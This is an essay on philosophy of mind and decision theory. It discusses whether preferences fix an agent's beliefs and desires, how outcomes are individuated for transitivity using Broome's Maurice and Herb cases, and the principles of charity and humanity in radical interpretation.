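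An interpreter might supply the missing facts by asking what Karl would do if coffee and juice were his only options, as decision theorists do when they treat choices as revealing preferences. Elliott replies that what Karl would do with other options is a poor guide to what he prefers now. Suppose Karl has a hundred options in his kitchen, including singing and dancing, and we remove all but the eighty-third and eighty-fourth. If his beliefs stay the same, we can't explain why he no longer takes the first option. If he learns that only two things are possible for him, his whole picture of his situation must change. His choice then reveals what he prefers in that very strange situation, which may differ from what he prefers in the kitchen.

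Elliott allows that the method works for small changes. We learn something about a diner's tastes if she orders the soup when the fish is unavailable. But the theorems require her ranking of everything, including gambles that nobody has offered her. An experimenter can describe such gambles to her, but has to know that she understands and believes the description. Davidson rejected Ramsey's method for a similar reason. The interpreter would have to understand the agent's language before starting.

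### Being representable as having a belief

Suppose we had the complete ranking and it satisfied Savage's constraints. This would show only that the agent's preferences match those of someone who has certain beliefs and utilities and maximises expected utility, not that the agent is such a person. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to representing a bank machine as a tireless human teller. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but still prefers the course of action that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem still yields the beliefs and utilities he had before the blow.

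An interpretationist would say that this story is impossible, because having certain beliefs and desires consists in having the preferences that fit them. That may be right, but it is a claim about the nature of belief and desire, which no theorem about preferences can prove. Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could say that they get a special pleasure from a large percentage discount, but if we count every bias and habit as a desire, "utility" just means whatever is left of preference once we subtract belief.

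The theorem's claim to find only one set of beliefs also depends on an assumption about desire. An undated draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, shows what happens if the value of an outcome can depend on the state in which it occurs. Take the walker again, with a 0.6 degree of belief in rain and utilities of 0 for getting wet, 5 for carrying an umbrella and 10 for having her hands free. Now suppose instead that her degree of belief in rain is only 0.2, but that every utility is three times as large if it rains and half as large if it stays dry:

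Taking the umbrella: (0.2 × 15) + (0.8 × 2.5) = 5

Leaving it: (0.2 × 0) + (0.8 × 5) = 4

These are the same expected utilities as before, and the two attributions also agree about every other act. The lower degree of belief in rain exactly cancels the greater importance of what happens in the rain. Savage's method gives 0.6 because it assumes that a prize is worth as much in one state as in another. This is reasonable for many small prizes, but the interpreter is assuming something about what the walker wants in order to find out what she believes.

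### Two descriptions of a promotion

Jeffrey's theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatized, doesn't need Savage's gambles. As Broome explains, some of these gambles are causally impossible, because tossing a coin can't determine tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey has people rank propositions as they might rank pieces of news, while keeping their actual beliefs about how the world works. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Elliott uses this measure of desire for Karl.

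The drawback is that preferences no longer fix a single set of probabilities. Suppose Ada and her colleague Ben are both up for promotion, and the firm may promote both, one or neither. Let X be the proposition that it promotes Ada, and Y the proposition that it promotes Ben. We start with one attribution of probabilities and desirabilities to Ada. We then get a second by multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 + 0.5 × its desirability, and dividing its desirability by the same factor.

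| World | Probability | Desirability | Factor | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| X only | 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Y only | 0.2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | −2 |
| Neither | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.67 |

The new probabilities add up to 1, as they should. On the first attribution, Ada thinks Ben's promotion more likely than her own:

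X: 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4

Y: 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5

On the second, she thinks her own more likely:

X: 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6

Y: 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55

Her preferences are the same on both. The desirability of Ben's promotion, for example, is (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.2 on the first attribution and (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.55 = 0.18 on the second. For the firm's passing Ben over, the figures are −0.2 and −0.22. In general, if a proposition has probability P and desirability U on the first attribution, then on the second it has:

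P′ = P × (1 + 0.5U)

U′ = U / (1 + 0.5U)

U′ rises whenever U rises, so both attributions give the same ranking of propositions by desirability. Their rankings also match after Ada learns any new evidence E, because she then wants A as much as she previously wanted A and E together, and the two attributions already gave the same ranking of such combinations.

We could have used any number between −1 and 1 in place of 0.5. Ada's preferences are therefore compatible with any degree of belief in her own promotion between 0 and 0.8, and any degree of belief in Ben's between 0.4 and 0.6. Using four worlds is a simplification, because Bolker's theorem assumes that every proposition divides into narrower ones, but his rule allows the same changes. Preferences fix the probabilities exactly only if desirability has no upper or lower limit, and Broome admits that it isn't clear what would be special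 about such preferences.

This underdetermination is in one way more troubling than Lewis's, because Karl will never learn what happened to his town after his death, whereas Ada will find out about the promotions and may already be planning around them. Even a bet wouldn't settle the question. Suppose she can have a small prize if the firm promotes her or the same prize if it promotes Ben, and she bets on Ben. She may think his promotion more likely, or she may think her own more likely but value the prize much more as a consolation if Ben were promoted and she weren't.

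Jeffrey's theory does fix some comparisons. If Ada finds two propositions equally desirable, their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes. On both attributions, she thinks the firm is three times as likely to promote both of them as to promote her alone.

### Three ways for the project to fail

In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson present a trilemma for an interpreter who relies on decision theory to attribute beliefs and desires. They argue that every existing theory has at least one of three faults: it leaves open which beliefs and desires are the right ones to attribute, it does not apply to ordinary people, or it requires information the interpreter could get only by already knowing what those people think.

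Jeffrey's theory has the first problem. In their example, someone compares "it will snow in London and I will have a successful career" with "it will snow in Copenhagen and I will have a successful career". They claim that her preferences leave open which she thinks more likely, and that the same holds for any two logically independent propositions unless the probability or desirability of one is close to 0. This is too strong, because if she doesn't care where it snows, the two propositions are equally desirable and the order of their probabilities is fixed. Their conclusion does hold for pairs like Ada's promotion and Ben's, which differ in desirability and are close enough in probability.

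The problem can also affect how we interpret a speaker's language. Davidson wanted to use Jeffrey's theory to identify which sentences a speaker holds true, and then to choose meanings that made most of those sentences true. If holding a sentence true means having a degree of belief above 0.5, Ada holds "I will be promoted" true on the second attribution but not on the first. An interpreter would then have a different list of sentences to fit meanings to under each attribution.

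Savage avoids this by assuming more, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that his theorem doesn't apply to real agents. The theorem requires a "constant act" for every consequence, meaning an act that produces that consequence whatever state the world is in. Later work by Gaifman and Liu reduces the requirement to two such acts. But suppose someone thinks a meteorite might soon wipe out humanity. A constant act would have to have the same consequence for her whether this happened or humanity survived for another 200,000 years, and it is hard to think of one. Elliott is more sympathetic, observing that a person who cared about only two or three things might well have acts that guaranteed each of them, but most people care about far more than that. People also violate some of the other constraints. In the experiments that Meacham and Weisberg cite, subjects regularly made choices that broke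 Savage's independence axiom, and some that broke transitivity.

Another way to repair Jeffrey's theory is to give the interpreter more information. The philosopher James Joyce adds facts about which propositions the agent is more confident in than others. This fixes the probabilities, but such facts are part of what the interpreter is trying to discover. In his dissertation, *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), Richard Bradley treats the non-uniqueness in Jeffrey's theory as a formal version of the general problem of inferring attitudes from behaviour, and looks for a solution in people's attitudes to conditional information. He later proved that preferences between certain "if" statements would be enough. For example, a diner might prefer to learn that if there is chicken there will be white wine, rather than that if there is beef there will be beer.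 We can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that no choice of meals would reveal which conditional she prefers. She could tell us, but only if we already understood her language.

### Whether the choice is like a choice of scale

Davidson compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and centigrade, so he might not have minded that choices leave so much open about beliefs and desires. Some of this freedom is certainly harmless. We can set the zero and unit of Ada's utilities as we like, just as one forecaster can give the chance of rain as 0.6 and another as 60 per cent without disagreeing.

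The two attributions to Ada differ by more than a choice of scale. Fahrenheit and centigrade always give the same answer about which of two days was warmer, but the attributions give different answers about which promotion Ada thinks more likely. Switching between temperature scales also preserves the relative sizes of differences. On the first attribution, the difference in desirability for Ada between her getting promoted and neither of them getting promoted is three times the difference between neither getting promoted and Ben alone getting promoted. On the second, the two differences are equal. Ada is more confident on the second attribution than on the first, and much more bothered by the thought of losing to Ben.

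A LessWrong post, *probability is real and value is complex*, views the freedom in Jeffrey's theory more favourably, as "wiggle room" between probability and preference that we can recognise from experience. This is partly right, since people who badly want something often can't say how much they expect it and how much they are only hoping. But a range from 0 to 0.8 is far wider than ordinary vagueness. Its width depends on how probable and how desirable Ada's promotion is on the first attribution, and on how far the desirabilities of the best and worst outcomes are from the average. It does not depend on how unsure Ada is of her own mind.

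Either attribution is enough to predict her choices, but the difference between them matters when we want to assess or help her. If her real chance of promotion is 0.4, Ada is right about it on the first attribution and overconfident on the second. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a fact about which of these she is. An interpretationist can give up that assumption, but then has to say that there is often no fact about whether someone is overconfident, even when she seems to have a definite opinion.

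### Whether a missing constraint would help

Lewis responded to excessive indeterminacy by continuing to look for constraints. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson call the hope of finding them foolhardy. They argue that any such constraints must be weak, because everyone with beliefs and desires has to satisfy them, and must apply to preferences, because only preferences might be knowable from behaviour. Weak constraints on preferences fix the product of probability and desirability but not the two separately. In Ada's case, both attributions give the four worlds the same products: 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.2.

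This is a good argument against looking for the solution in another representation theorem. It is less convincing against Lewis, whose principle of charity applies directly to beliefs. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that an interpreter can't use charity at the start, since judging whether a belief is reasonable requires knowing what the agent believed before and how she understood her evidence. But on Elliott's account of Lewis's method, the interpreter compares complete attributions, each with its own starting beliefs, and looks for the one that best satisfies all the constraints together. The interpreter therefore doesn't have to discover Ada's beliefs before evaluating them.

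Suppose Ada has seen the firm promote four in every ten people in her position. This would support the first attribution, on which her degree of belief that she will be promoted is 0.4, and count against any on which it is close to 0 or 0.8. The second attribution, on which it is 0.6, is harder to dismiss, because she might reasonably think herself better than the average candidate. An interpreter who agreed with her would find it the more charitable attribution.

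## Which differences between outcomes may count

Transitivity, the simplest consistency axiom in theorems like Savage's, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C, which rules out cycles. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, treat it as a requirement on the preferences a person holds at one time, over a fixed set of mutually exclusive options. Someone who picks tea over coffee on Monday, coffee over water on Tuesday and water over tea on Wednesday may have changed her mind rather than violated transitivity. And if Tuesday's water came from the tap and Wednesday's was sparkling, her choices form no cycle, because she was choosing among four drinks.

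Most people would count tap water and sparkling water as different drinks. In other cases it is much less clear whether a difference between two outcomes makes them distinct objects of preference. Philosophers call this the problem of individuating outcomes. Until an interpreter can answer it, she can't say whether anyone's choices violate transitivity.

### Maurice and the polite guest

Broome illustrated the problem with a man named Maurice. Given a choice between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays at home. Given Rome or a mountaineering trip, he goes to Rome. Given mountaineering or home, he goes mountaineering. His preferences seem to form a cycle:

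home > Rome > mountaineering > home

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) sets out Maurice's explanation for his preferences. Visiting cities bores him, so he would rather stay at home than go to Rome. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather go to Rome than climb. But he thinks it cowardly to turn down mountaineering just to stay at home, and he doesn't want to be a coward. Turning it down for Rome doesn't trouble him, because that seems cultured.

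If this is how Maurice sees things, "staying at home" covers two outcomes. Call it Hr when the alternative was Rome and Hm when the alternative was mountaineering. Only Hm involves cowardice, and his ranking is now:

Hr > Rome > mountaineering > Hm

The cycle has gone, although Maurice does exactly what he did before.

In a similar case from the economist Amartya Sen, the finer description is plainly right. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) retells it. A guest chooses between two pieces of fruit, and his host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the big apple and the small one, he politely takes the small one. Nobody would call him confused, because a polite guest cares which fruit his host gets, so taking the big apple and leaving an orange is a different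 outcome from taking the big apple and leaving a small one. We could check this explanation by seeing what he chooses when the host has a bowl of big apples in the kitchen. He would presumably take the big one.

### The emptiness problem

The method that made Maurice's and the guest's choices consistent works on any cycle of preferences. If we label every outcome with the menu it came from, Maurice's three choices involve six different outcomes.

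| Menu | He takes | He turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home, with Rome on offer | Rome, with home on offer |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome, with mountaineering on offer | Mountaineering, with Rome on offer |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering, with home on offer | Home, with mountaineering on offer |

In a cycle, each outcome is chosen over one outcome and rejected for another. Here each outcome belongs to a single menu, so it is compared with only one other. The same is true for any agent and any number of options, as long as the agent always chooses the same way from a given pair. Pairwise choices then cannot form a cycle, and transitivity rules out none of them. This is the emptiness problem, which Broome also raised for Savage's independence axiom.

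Filipović gives the example of Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb picks Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat, because he hates buying Fiat when Volkswagen is available but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If we treat buying Fiat over Renault and buying Fiat over Volkswagen as different outcomes, we have to accept that Herb's preferences are as transitive as Maurice's. But most people would say that his preferences are circular.

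### Broome's two remedies

Both of Broome's remedies depend on what he called a justifier, a difference between two outcomes that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under the principle of individuation, we should count outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a justifier. Under the rational requirement of indifference, we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but a person must be indifferent between two of them if and only if they do not differ in a justifier.

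If the presence of Volkswagen on the menu is not a justifier, the principle of individuation treats buying Fiat as the same outcome whether or not Volkswagen is on the menu, so Herb's preferences form a cycle. The requirement of indifference allows two outcomes, buying Fiat when Volkswagen is off the menu and buying Fiat when it is on the menu, but Herb must be indifferent between them. He prefers the first to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to the second. Transitivity therefore requires him to prefer the first to the second, which conflicts with the required indifference, so he is irrational under either principle.

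For Maurice, the result depends on whether staying at home really is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering. Broome tied justifiers to the goodness of outcomes, so Maurice has a justifier if cowardice makes his evening at home worse. Filipović doubts that we can apply this test without already knowing the answer. Suppose that Maurice would spend the evening watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to visit some. The silliness might make the evening worse, or it might be a feeling he shouldn't have. It is hard to say which without first deciding whether he may rationally prefer an evening at home that doesn't follow such a refusal.

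In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome used the emptiness problem against followers of David Hume. Humeans believe that no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, including cycles, while extreme Humeans put no rational limits on preferences at all.

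A moderate Humean needs something like Broome's remedies, since otherwise her ban on cyclic preferences rules nothing out. But the requirement of indifference forbids Herb to prefer one purchase of Fiat to the other, whatever else he prefers, so it restricts a single preference. The principle of individuation imposes the same restriction less openly, because it counts the two purchases as one outcome on the grounds that a preference between them would be irrational. Broome concluded, in a passage Mamou quotes, that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean."

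### Preferences that no choice can reveal

Transitivity still constrains Maurice's preferences after we split his outcomes. He prefers Hr (staying at home when the alternative is Rome) to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so he must prefer Hr to mountaineering. Nobody can offer him a choice between Hr and mountaineering, because in Hr the alternative is Rome. Broome therefore claimed only that the moderate Humean can put no limits on practical preferences, the ones a person could act on.

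James Dreier replied in 1996 that the other preferences are enough. Maurice can imagine an evening at home without cowardice and ask whether he would prefer it to mountaineering. If he would, his preferences are coherent. He is irrational if he wouldn't, or if he had never noticed the cycle and doesn't care how his options compare with their alternatives. This test is attractive to a Humean because it relies only on Maurice's own further preferences.

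Mamou offers two counterexamples. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city, but she prefers home to Rome because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her choices seem as reasonable as his, yet nothing suggests that she prefers Hr to mountaineering. Alanis is like Mauricette except that she does prefer Hr, because she enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome even more than skiing. She passes the test, although her feeling about Rome explains her cycle. Mamou concludes that passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality.

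In Mauricette's case, we seem only to have split the wrong outcome. She cares about what she gave up to be in Rome, so we should distinguish Rome when she could have stayed at home from Rome when she could have gone mountaineering. She prefers the second kind of visit to mountaineering, mountaineering to home, and home to the first kind of visit. To be coherent, she must also prefer the second kind of visit to home, and she probably does, since she loves Rome when she isn't homesick. Alanis is harder for an interpreter, who might take her answer as a sign that she fears looking like a coward.

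Mamou expects Dreier to say that we should test every such preference, and objects that this is too demanding. With three options there are 15 pairs of labelled outcomes, but the agent can face only three of them. With ten options, she can face only 45 of the 4,005 pairs.

Filipović's objection is more serious. We can easily suppose that Herb has all the preferences the test demands, such as preferring Fiat-when-Renault-is-the-alternative to Volkswagen. He then passes the test, but his choices look no more sensible than before. Also, only talk could reveal these preferences to an interpreter, as with the preferences between conditionals that Bradley discusses.

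### Properties people care about

In Maurice's explanation, the menu mattered only because it affected whether he was being a coward. Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that preferences generally depend in this way on the properties of outcomes. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to go to the cinema tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend time with him. John both wants and doesn't want the same evening out, because it has two properties that matter to him. According to Pettit, decision theory starts from people's attitudes to outcomes and cannot be used to determine when two outcomes are the same. For that we need to know which properties matter to people, and we learn this from everyday psychology.

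Mamou finds the appeal to everyday psychology unsupported, but it has a practical advantage for interpreters because the same property can appear on more than one menu. Suppose, as in Mamou's version of the story, that what Maurice minds is looking like a coward, and that a travel agent offers him each choice in private. If he still prefers home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, he should now also prefer home to mountaineering, since nobody will ever know that he refused. If he chooses mountaineering over home anyway, the proposed explanation fails and his preferences are cyclic again. Labelling outcomes by their menus yields no such prediction, because "home, with mountaineering on offer" describes both the private choice and the public one.

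Properties alone don't solve the emptiness problem, because being offered alongside Volkswagen is a property too. Filipović thinks excluding properties of that kind wouldn't be enough either, and imagines that Herb expects Italian shares to do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. This version of Herb is easier to criticise than Filipović allows. If returns are all he wants, and all three of his choices reflect the returns he expects, then he expects Fiat to beat Renault, Renault to beat Volkswagen and Volkswagen to beat Fiat. Those expectations can't all be true, so we can criticise his beliefs as logically inconsistent without judging his preferences.

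### Choosing a description first

Mamou's main reply to Broome is that decision theory isn't meant to settle how we describe a choice. Anyone who applies the theory assumes that the description already includes everything the agent cares about. For example, a textbook question about how you would bet on the colour of a ball assumes that you care about the money and not about the beauty of the colours. Maurice can describe his situation with three outcomes or with four, but he can't claim that both descriptions capture exactly what matters to him. His preferences are cyclic and irrational if he cares only about where he goes, but neither if he also cares about cowardice. Mamou would leave the choice between the descriptions to a separate theory of representation. A moderate Humean can then keep transitivity, since her view concerns preferences over outcomes that are already described.

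Mamou applies this to an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Their subjects imagined a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. Most preferred a programme that would save 200 people to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But when the choice was between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would, most preferred the gamble. The two pairs of programmes are the same if only the number of deaths matters. Mamou points out that the charge of inconsistency depends on this assumption, and on whether the subjects regard "be saved" and "not die" as equivalent. That is correct, but the charge still seems fair, because most people who saw the two pairs side by side would probably agree that they were the same, and wouldn't defend the difference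 as Maurice defends his.

In Jeffrey's theory, a proposition's desirability comes out the same however finely we divide the ways it could come true, so the choice of description might seem unimportant. Suppose that for Maurice, staying at home has a desirability of 8 if it involves no cowardice and 1 if it does, while Rome has 6 and mountaineering 3. Suppose he also thinks that, if he stays, he is equally likely to do so with or without cowardice.

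Staying at home: (0.5 × 8) + (0.5 × 1) = 4.5

Home now ranks between Rome and mountaineering, and there is no cycle. Maurice's choices look cyclic only because he learns from each offer which kind of evening at home he would have. But in Jeffrey's theory, "buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer" can also have its own desirability, so we still need to know whether Herb cares that Volkswagen is on offer.

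Filipović thinks Mamou's theory of representation would face a dilemma. If the description of an outcome includes whatever the agent finds relevant, it includes Herb's menus, and transitivity again places no constraint on preferences. If the theory excludes some of what the agent finds relevant, as Broome's remedies did, the Humean has the same reason to reject it. Mamou concedes that an argument against Humeanism might still succeed at this earlier stage.

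### Going back to coarse outcomes

A different response is to stop splitting outcomes. Filipović recommends this partly because of the money pump, a popular argument for transitivity. Suppose Maurice has a place on a mountaineering trip. He pays a trader a small fee to exchange it for a trip to Rome, and another to stay at home instead. The trader then offers him the mountaineering trip again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third fee and ends up with the trip he started with and less money. Describing his outcomes more finely makes his preferences transitive but doesn't stop him from losing money.

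Broome thought this trick unfair because the new offer spoils the evening at home that Maurice has just paid for. He compared it to stealing someone's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader knows nothing that Maurice doesn't. In *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments* (2023), Filipović had already argued that under Mamou's solution, Humeans must either accept Broome's conclusions or lose the money pump as a defence of their axioms.

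Filipović later proposed identifying outcomes with things people can choose or exchange whatever the alternatives are, such as a trip to Rome. Maurice's preferences are then cyclic but may still be rational, because rationality requires transitivity only in some kinds of situation. If all three options are acceptable to him, he can also avoid switching endlessly between them by taking the first one that comes up.

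Describing outcomes coarsely keeps transitivity from being an empty requirement, but an interpreter still has to decide which differences between outcomes may count. She has to say why Maurice's cycle is reasonable and Herb's isn't, and her answer will refer to the differences she thinks each of them cares about. The coarse description also leaves out the polite guest's reason for his choice, and she needs that reason to predict what he will do when there are more apples in the kitchen.

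### The interpreter's question

Broome asked which differences it is rational to care about, whereas an interpreter needs to know which differences a particular person does care about. Even an extreme Humean can answer the second question, because one can deny that Herb has a certain preference without condemning it. This also gives the interpreter a way out of Filipović's dilemma. By stipulation, Herb's only aim is a high return, and Fiat shares pay the same whether or not Volkswagen was on the menu. The menu affects his feelings, but it doesn't follow that he cares about it. If he doesn't care about the menu, he is making a mistake by his own standards.

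An interpreter can call a choice incoherent only if she has already limited the distinctions she is willing to attribute. Otherwise, she could explain every apparent mistake by a further difference that mattered to the agent. Testing the explanation in new situations helps, but she can usually keep it by changing it slightly. If Maurice goes mountaineering even when the choice is private, she can say that he minds being a coward in his own eyes, which is believable because many people do. To defend Herb's choices as coherent in the same way, she would have to say that he cares, for its own sake, which other shares were on the list when he bought Fiat. To decide whether anyone could care about that, she needs a view about what people can desire, which transitivity doesn't provide.

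## Limits on what an agent can be taken to want

Most people would deny that Herb cares, for its own sake, which other shares were on the list, because they can't see why anyone would. Several philosophers have turned this reaction into a rule of interpretation. They accept that many attributions fit an agent's evidence and choices, and they add limits on which beliefs and desires an interpreter may attribute to her.

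### Charity, humanity and rationalisation

Davidson's limit is the principle of charity. He argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that someone who hears an unknown language has to work out at the same time what the speakers mean and what they believe. Charity assumes that the speakers are mostly right, so a sentence they accept whenever rain is falling probably means that it is raining. Lewis quotes Davidson's aim of finding a person consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". The interpreter judges what is true and good by their own opinions.

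Richard Grandy proposed a different rule in 1973, the principle of humanity. Under this principle, an interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires to a person so that the relations among her beliefs, her desires and the world are as similar as possible to our own. Roughly, we should attribute to her what we would think and want in her place, including the mistakes we would make.

Lewis paired the Rationalization Principle, which requires that Karl have good reasons for what he does, with a principle he called Charity, which is closer to Grandy's rule than to Davidson's. Charity requires a single method of reasoning that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. It also requires a single set of basic values that, combined with our beliefs, would produce roughly our desires and, combined with Karl's beliefs, would produce roughly his.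 The match is only rough because upbringing differs. Karl may never have learned to avoid hasty generalisations, or may have learned to like raw eel.

Suppose Marta walks for an hour each morning to fetch water from a spring, although there is a safe well beside her house. Everyone in her village has told her since childhood that the well water makes people ill. She may believe them and want clean water, or she may believe that the well is safe and go to the spring because she enjoys the walk. Both explanations fit her trips. If charity means maximising true beliefs, it favours the second explanation. Grandy's principle favours the first, because we would have made the same mistake in her place. Lewis's Rationalization Principle doesn't decide between them, since both give her a good reason to go, but his version of Charity also favours the first.

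To see where Lewis and Grandy differ, suppose instead that a chemist tests the well and convinces Marta that it is safe. On the first morning afterwards, she walks to the spring as usual and remembers the test only when she arrives. From then on she uses the well. Under Grandy's principle, we can say that she walked to the spring out of habit, as many of us would have. Under Lewis's Rationalization Principle, we should look for beliefs and desires that made the walk her best option that morning, such as a lingering doubt about the test. But she had no reason to doubt it, so Lewis's two principles favour different attributions. Lewis could still accept that she acted from habit, but he would have to count it as one of the occasional lapses he allowed.

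The story about the enjoyable walk is unfair to Davidson, because he applied charity to a person's beliefs as a whole, and one mistake about a well hardly matters if most of the others are true. The problem is worse if Marta's village has a mistaken theory of disease that affects many of its people's beliefs. An interpreter who maximised true beliefs would then credit the villagers with views about bacteria that they had never been given reason to hold. Siantonas (2023) proposes instead that the correct interpretation is the one on which an agent is best disposed to know things. On that view, there seems to be little to gain by attributing to Marta a true belief without evidence, since it wouldn't be knowledge. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, treats charity as a special case of a rule for attributing beliefs and practices we can explain, and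 Marta's mistake is easy to explain.

### Whose opinions count

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek are among the critics who object that charity depends on who interprets. A neighbour who also thinks the well is unsafe would maximise what he considers true beliefs by attributing that belief to Marta, while the chemist would do so by attributing the opposite belief. But what Marta believes surely doesn't depend on which of them is interpreting her.

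Lewis anticipated the complaint that the interpreter's standard is "only our opinion", and answered, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is a good answer if the interpreter is trying to find out what Marta thinks, because the interpreter has no other opinions to use, but a bad one if the principle is supposed to determine what she thinks. Grandy's principle does better, since the neighbour and the chemist can agree about what a person would believe after hearing the same warning all her life, though they might still disagree about what she would want.

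*Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) offers Lewis a better defence. On this reading, the limits belong to the common-sense theory of persons that everyone uses, and don't depend on any interpreter's own opinions about wells. Beliefs and desires still depend on a human theory in the sense that it defines the words "belief" and "desire", but the neighbour and the chemist share that theory.

McGinn's *Radical interpretation and epistemology* denies that attributing beliefs requires charity. McGinn argues that if interpretation guaranteed that most of our beliefs were true, sceptical worries about the external world and other minds would not arise, an absurd result. Davidson concluded that we can't be wrong about nearly everything, so this argument wouldn't have moved him. McGinn would attribute perceptual experiences to a person before attributing beliefs and meanings.

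This suits Marta's case, because we would start from what she has heard about the well. But to infer her beliefs from what she has heard, we have to assume that she responds to testimony fairly normally. McGinn's method doesn't assume that most of her beliefs are true, but it still needs something like Grandy's principle. We may also be unable to identify her experiences before her beliefs. On Lewis's theory, as Elliott explains it, a state counts as the experience of seeing something round partly because it leads to the belief that something round is there.

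### A city full of contradictions

Davidson's principle of charity requires consistency as well as truth. O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, imagines a city called Gullible, where people regard trust as the highest virtue and believe whatever anyone tells them. Tourists have started lying to them for fun. The citizens believe that the Earth is round, because they have investigated it, and also that it is flat, because a tourist said so. They say they expect no rain but take their raincoats. They argue fiercely that meat is murder, then eat steak tartare with visitors.

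Davidson could allow a few contradictions among mostly consistent beliefs, but in Gullible contradictions are everywhere. We can still understand the citizens, because we can imagine caring so much about trust that we would rather contradict ourselves than doubt a guest. O'Brien concludes that rationality is not a set of logical principles, and that we make sense of people by imagining ourselves thinking as they do.

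O'Brien's example of Gullible, whose people are inconsistent overall, is a good objection to any rule against attributing widespread contradictions, but it doesn't make logic irrelevant to interpretation. To explain why a citizen believes that the Earth is flat, we have to say she believes that a tourist told her so and that she ought to trust tourists. The explanation would fail if she also believed the opposite of both. O'Brien also supposes that a citizen is aware of at most one of two contradictory beliefs at a time, and can act sensibly on that one. We understand each thing the citizens do by finding a small, consistent set of beliefs and desires that explains it.

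### Whether any behaviour could count against the principles

Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that Lewis's two principles are "trivially confirmed by any and all instances of Karl's behavior". Whatever Karl does, we can invent some ultimate desire that his behaviour efficiently satisfies. To be consistent, we must also explain our own apparently irrational acts by desires we never knew we had. Piper also thinks charity conceals real differences between people, because it assumes that Karl is basically like us.

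The objection is correct about the Rationalization Principle on its own. Elliott discusses an extreme example from Robert Williams, in which an agent is always certain that the thing she does is the only thing she can do. She is bound to choose her best option, because she never thinks she has another. But nobody with a normal history of evidence would reasonably believe this, so the attribution violates Lewis's Charity. Some attribution will satisfy the Rationalization Principle whatever Karl does, and some attribution will satisfy Charity whatever he has seen and heard, but it doesn't follow that any single attribution will satisfy both.

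Piper's more serious complaint, about concealed differences, also assumes that the principles exclude something, since otherwise they couldn't hide what Karl really wants. An interpreter who expects Karl to share her values will tend to explain a strange act by attributing a strange belief to him, when the act may instead come from a strange desire.

### A saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what he wants it for, he says he just wants it, for no further purpose. Anscombe thought we couldn't understand him until he told us what was desirable about having it.

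Lewis made a similar point part of his theory. Some contents are more eligible than others, meaning that they are better candidates for what a person believes or wants, and an unreasonable system of beliefs and desires is never the correct one if a more reasonable system fits as well. Elliott quotes Lewis's remark that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible" and distinguishes three kinds of limit:

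- **Basic desires:** some things are poor candidates for what a person wants for its own sake.
- **Starting beliefs:** some hypotheses are too implausible for a person to favour before she has any evidence.
- **Contents:** some contents are too artificial or disjointed to be what a person believes or wants.

The best known of these limits is Lewis's, which concerns artificial contents. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) explains how it works for language. A property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of the basic properties of physics, and the best theory of what people's words mean balances the naturalness of the meanings against fit. But naturalness doesn't explain what is wrong with wanting a saucer of mud. Warmth and friendship would also need very long definitions in terms of physics, and most people want both. If something is wrong with wanting the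 mud, it is that mud is not worth wanting for its own sake.

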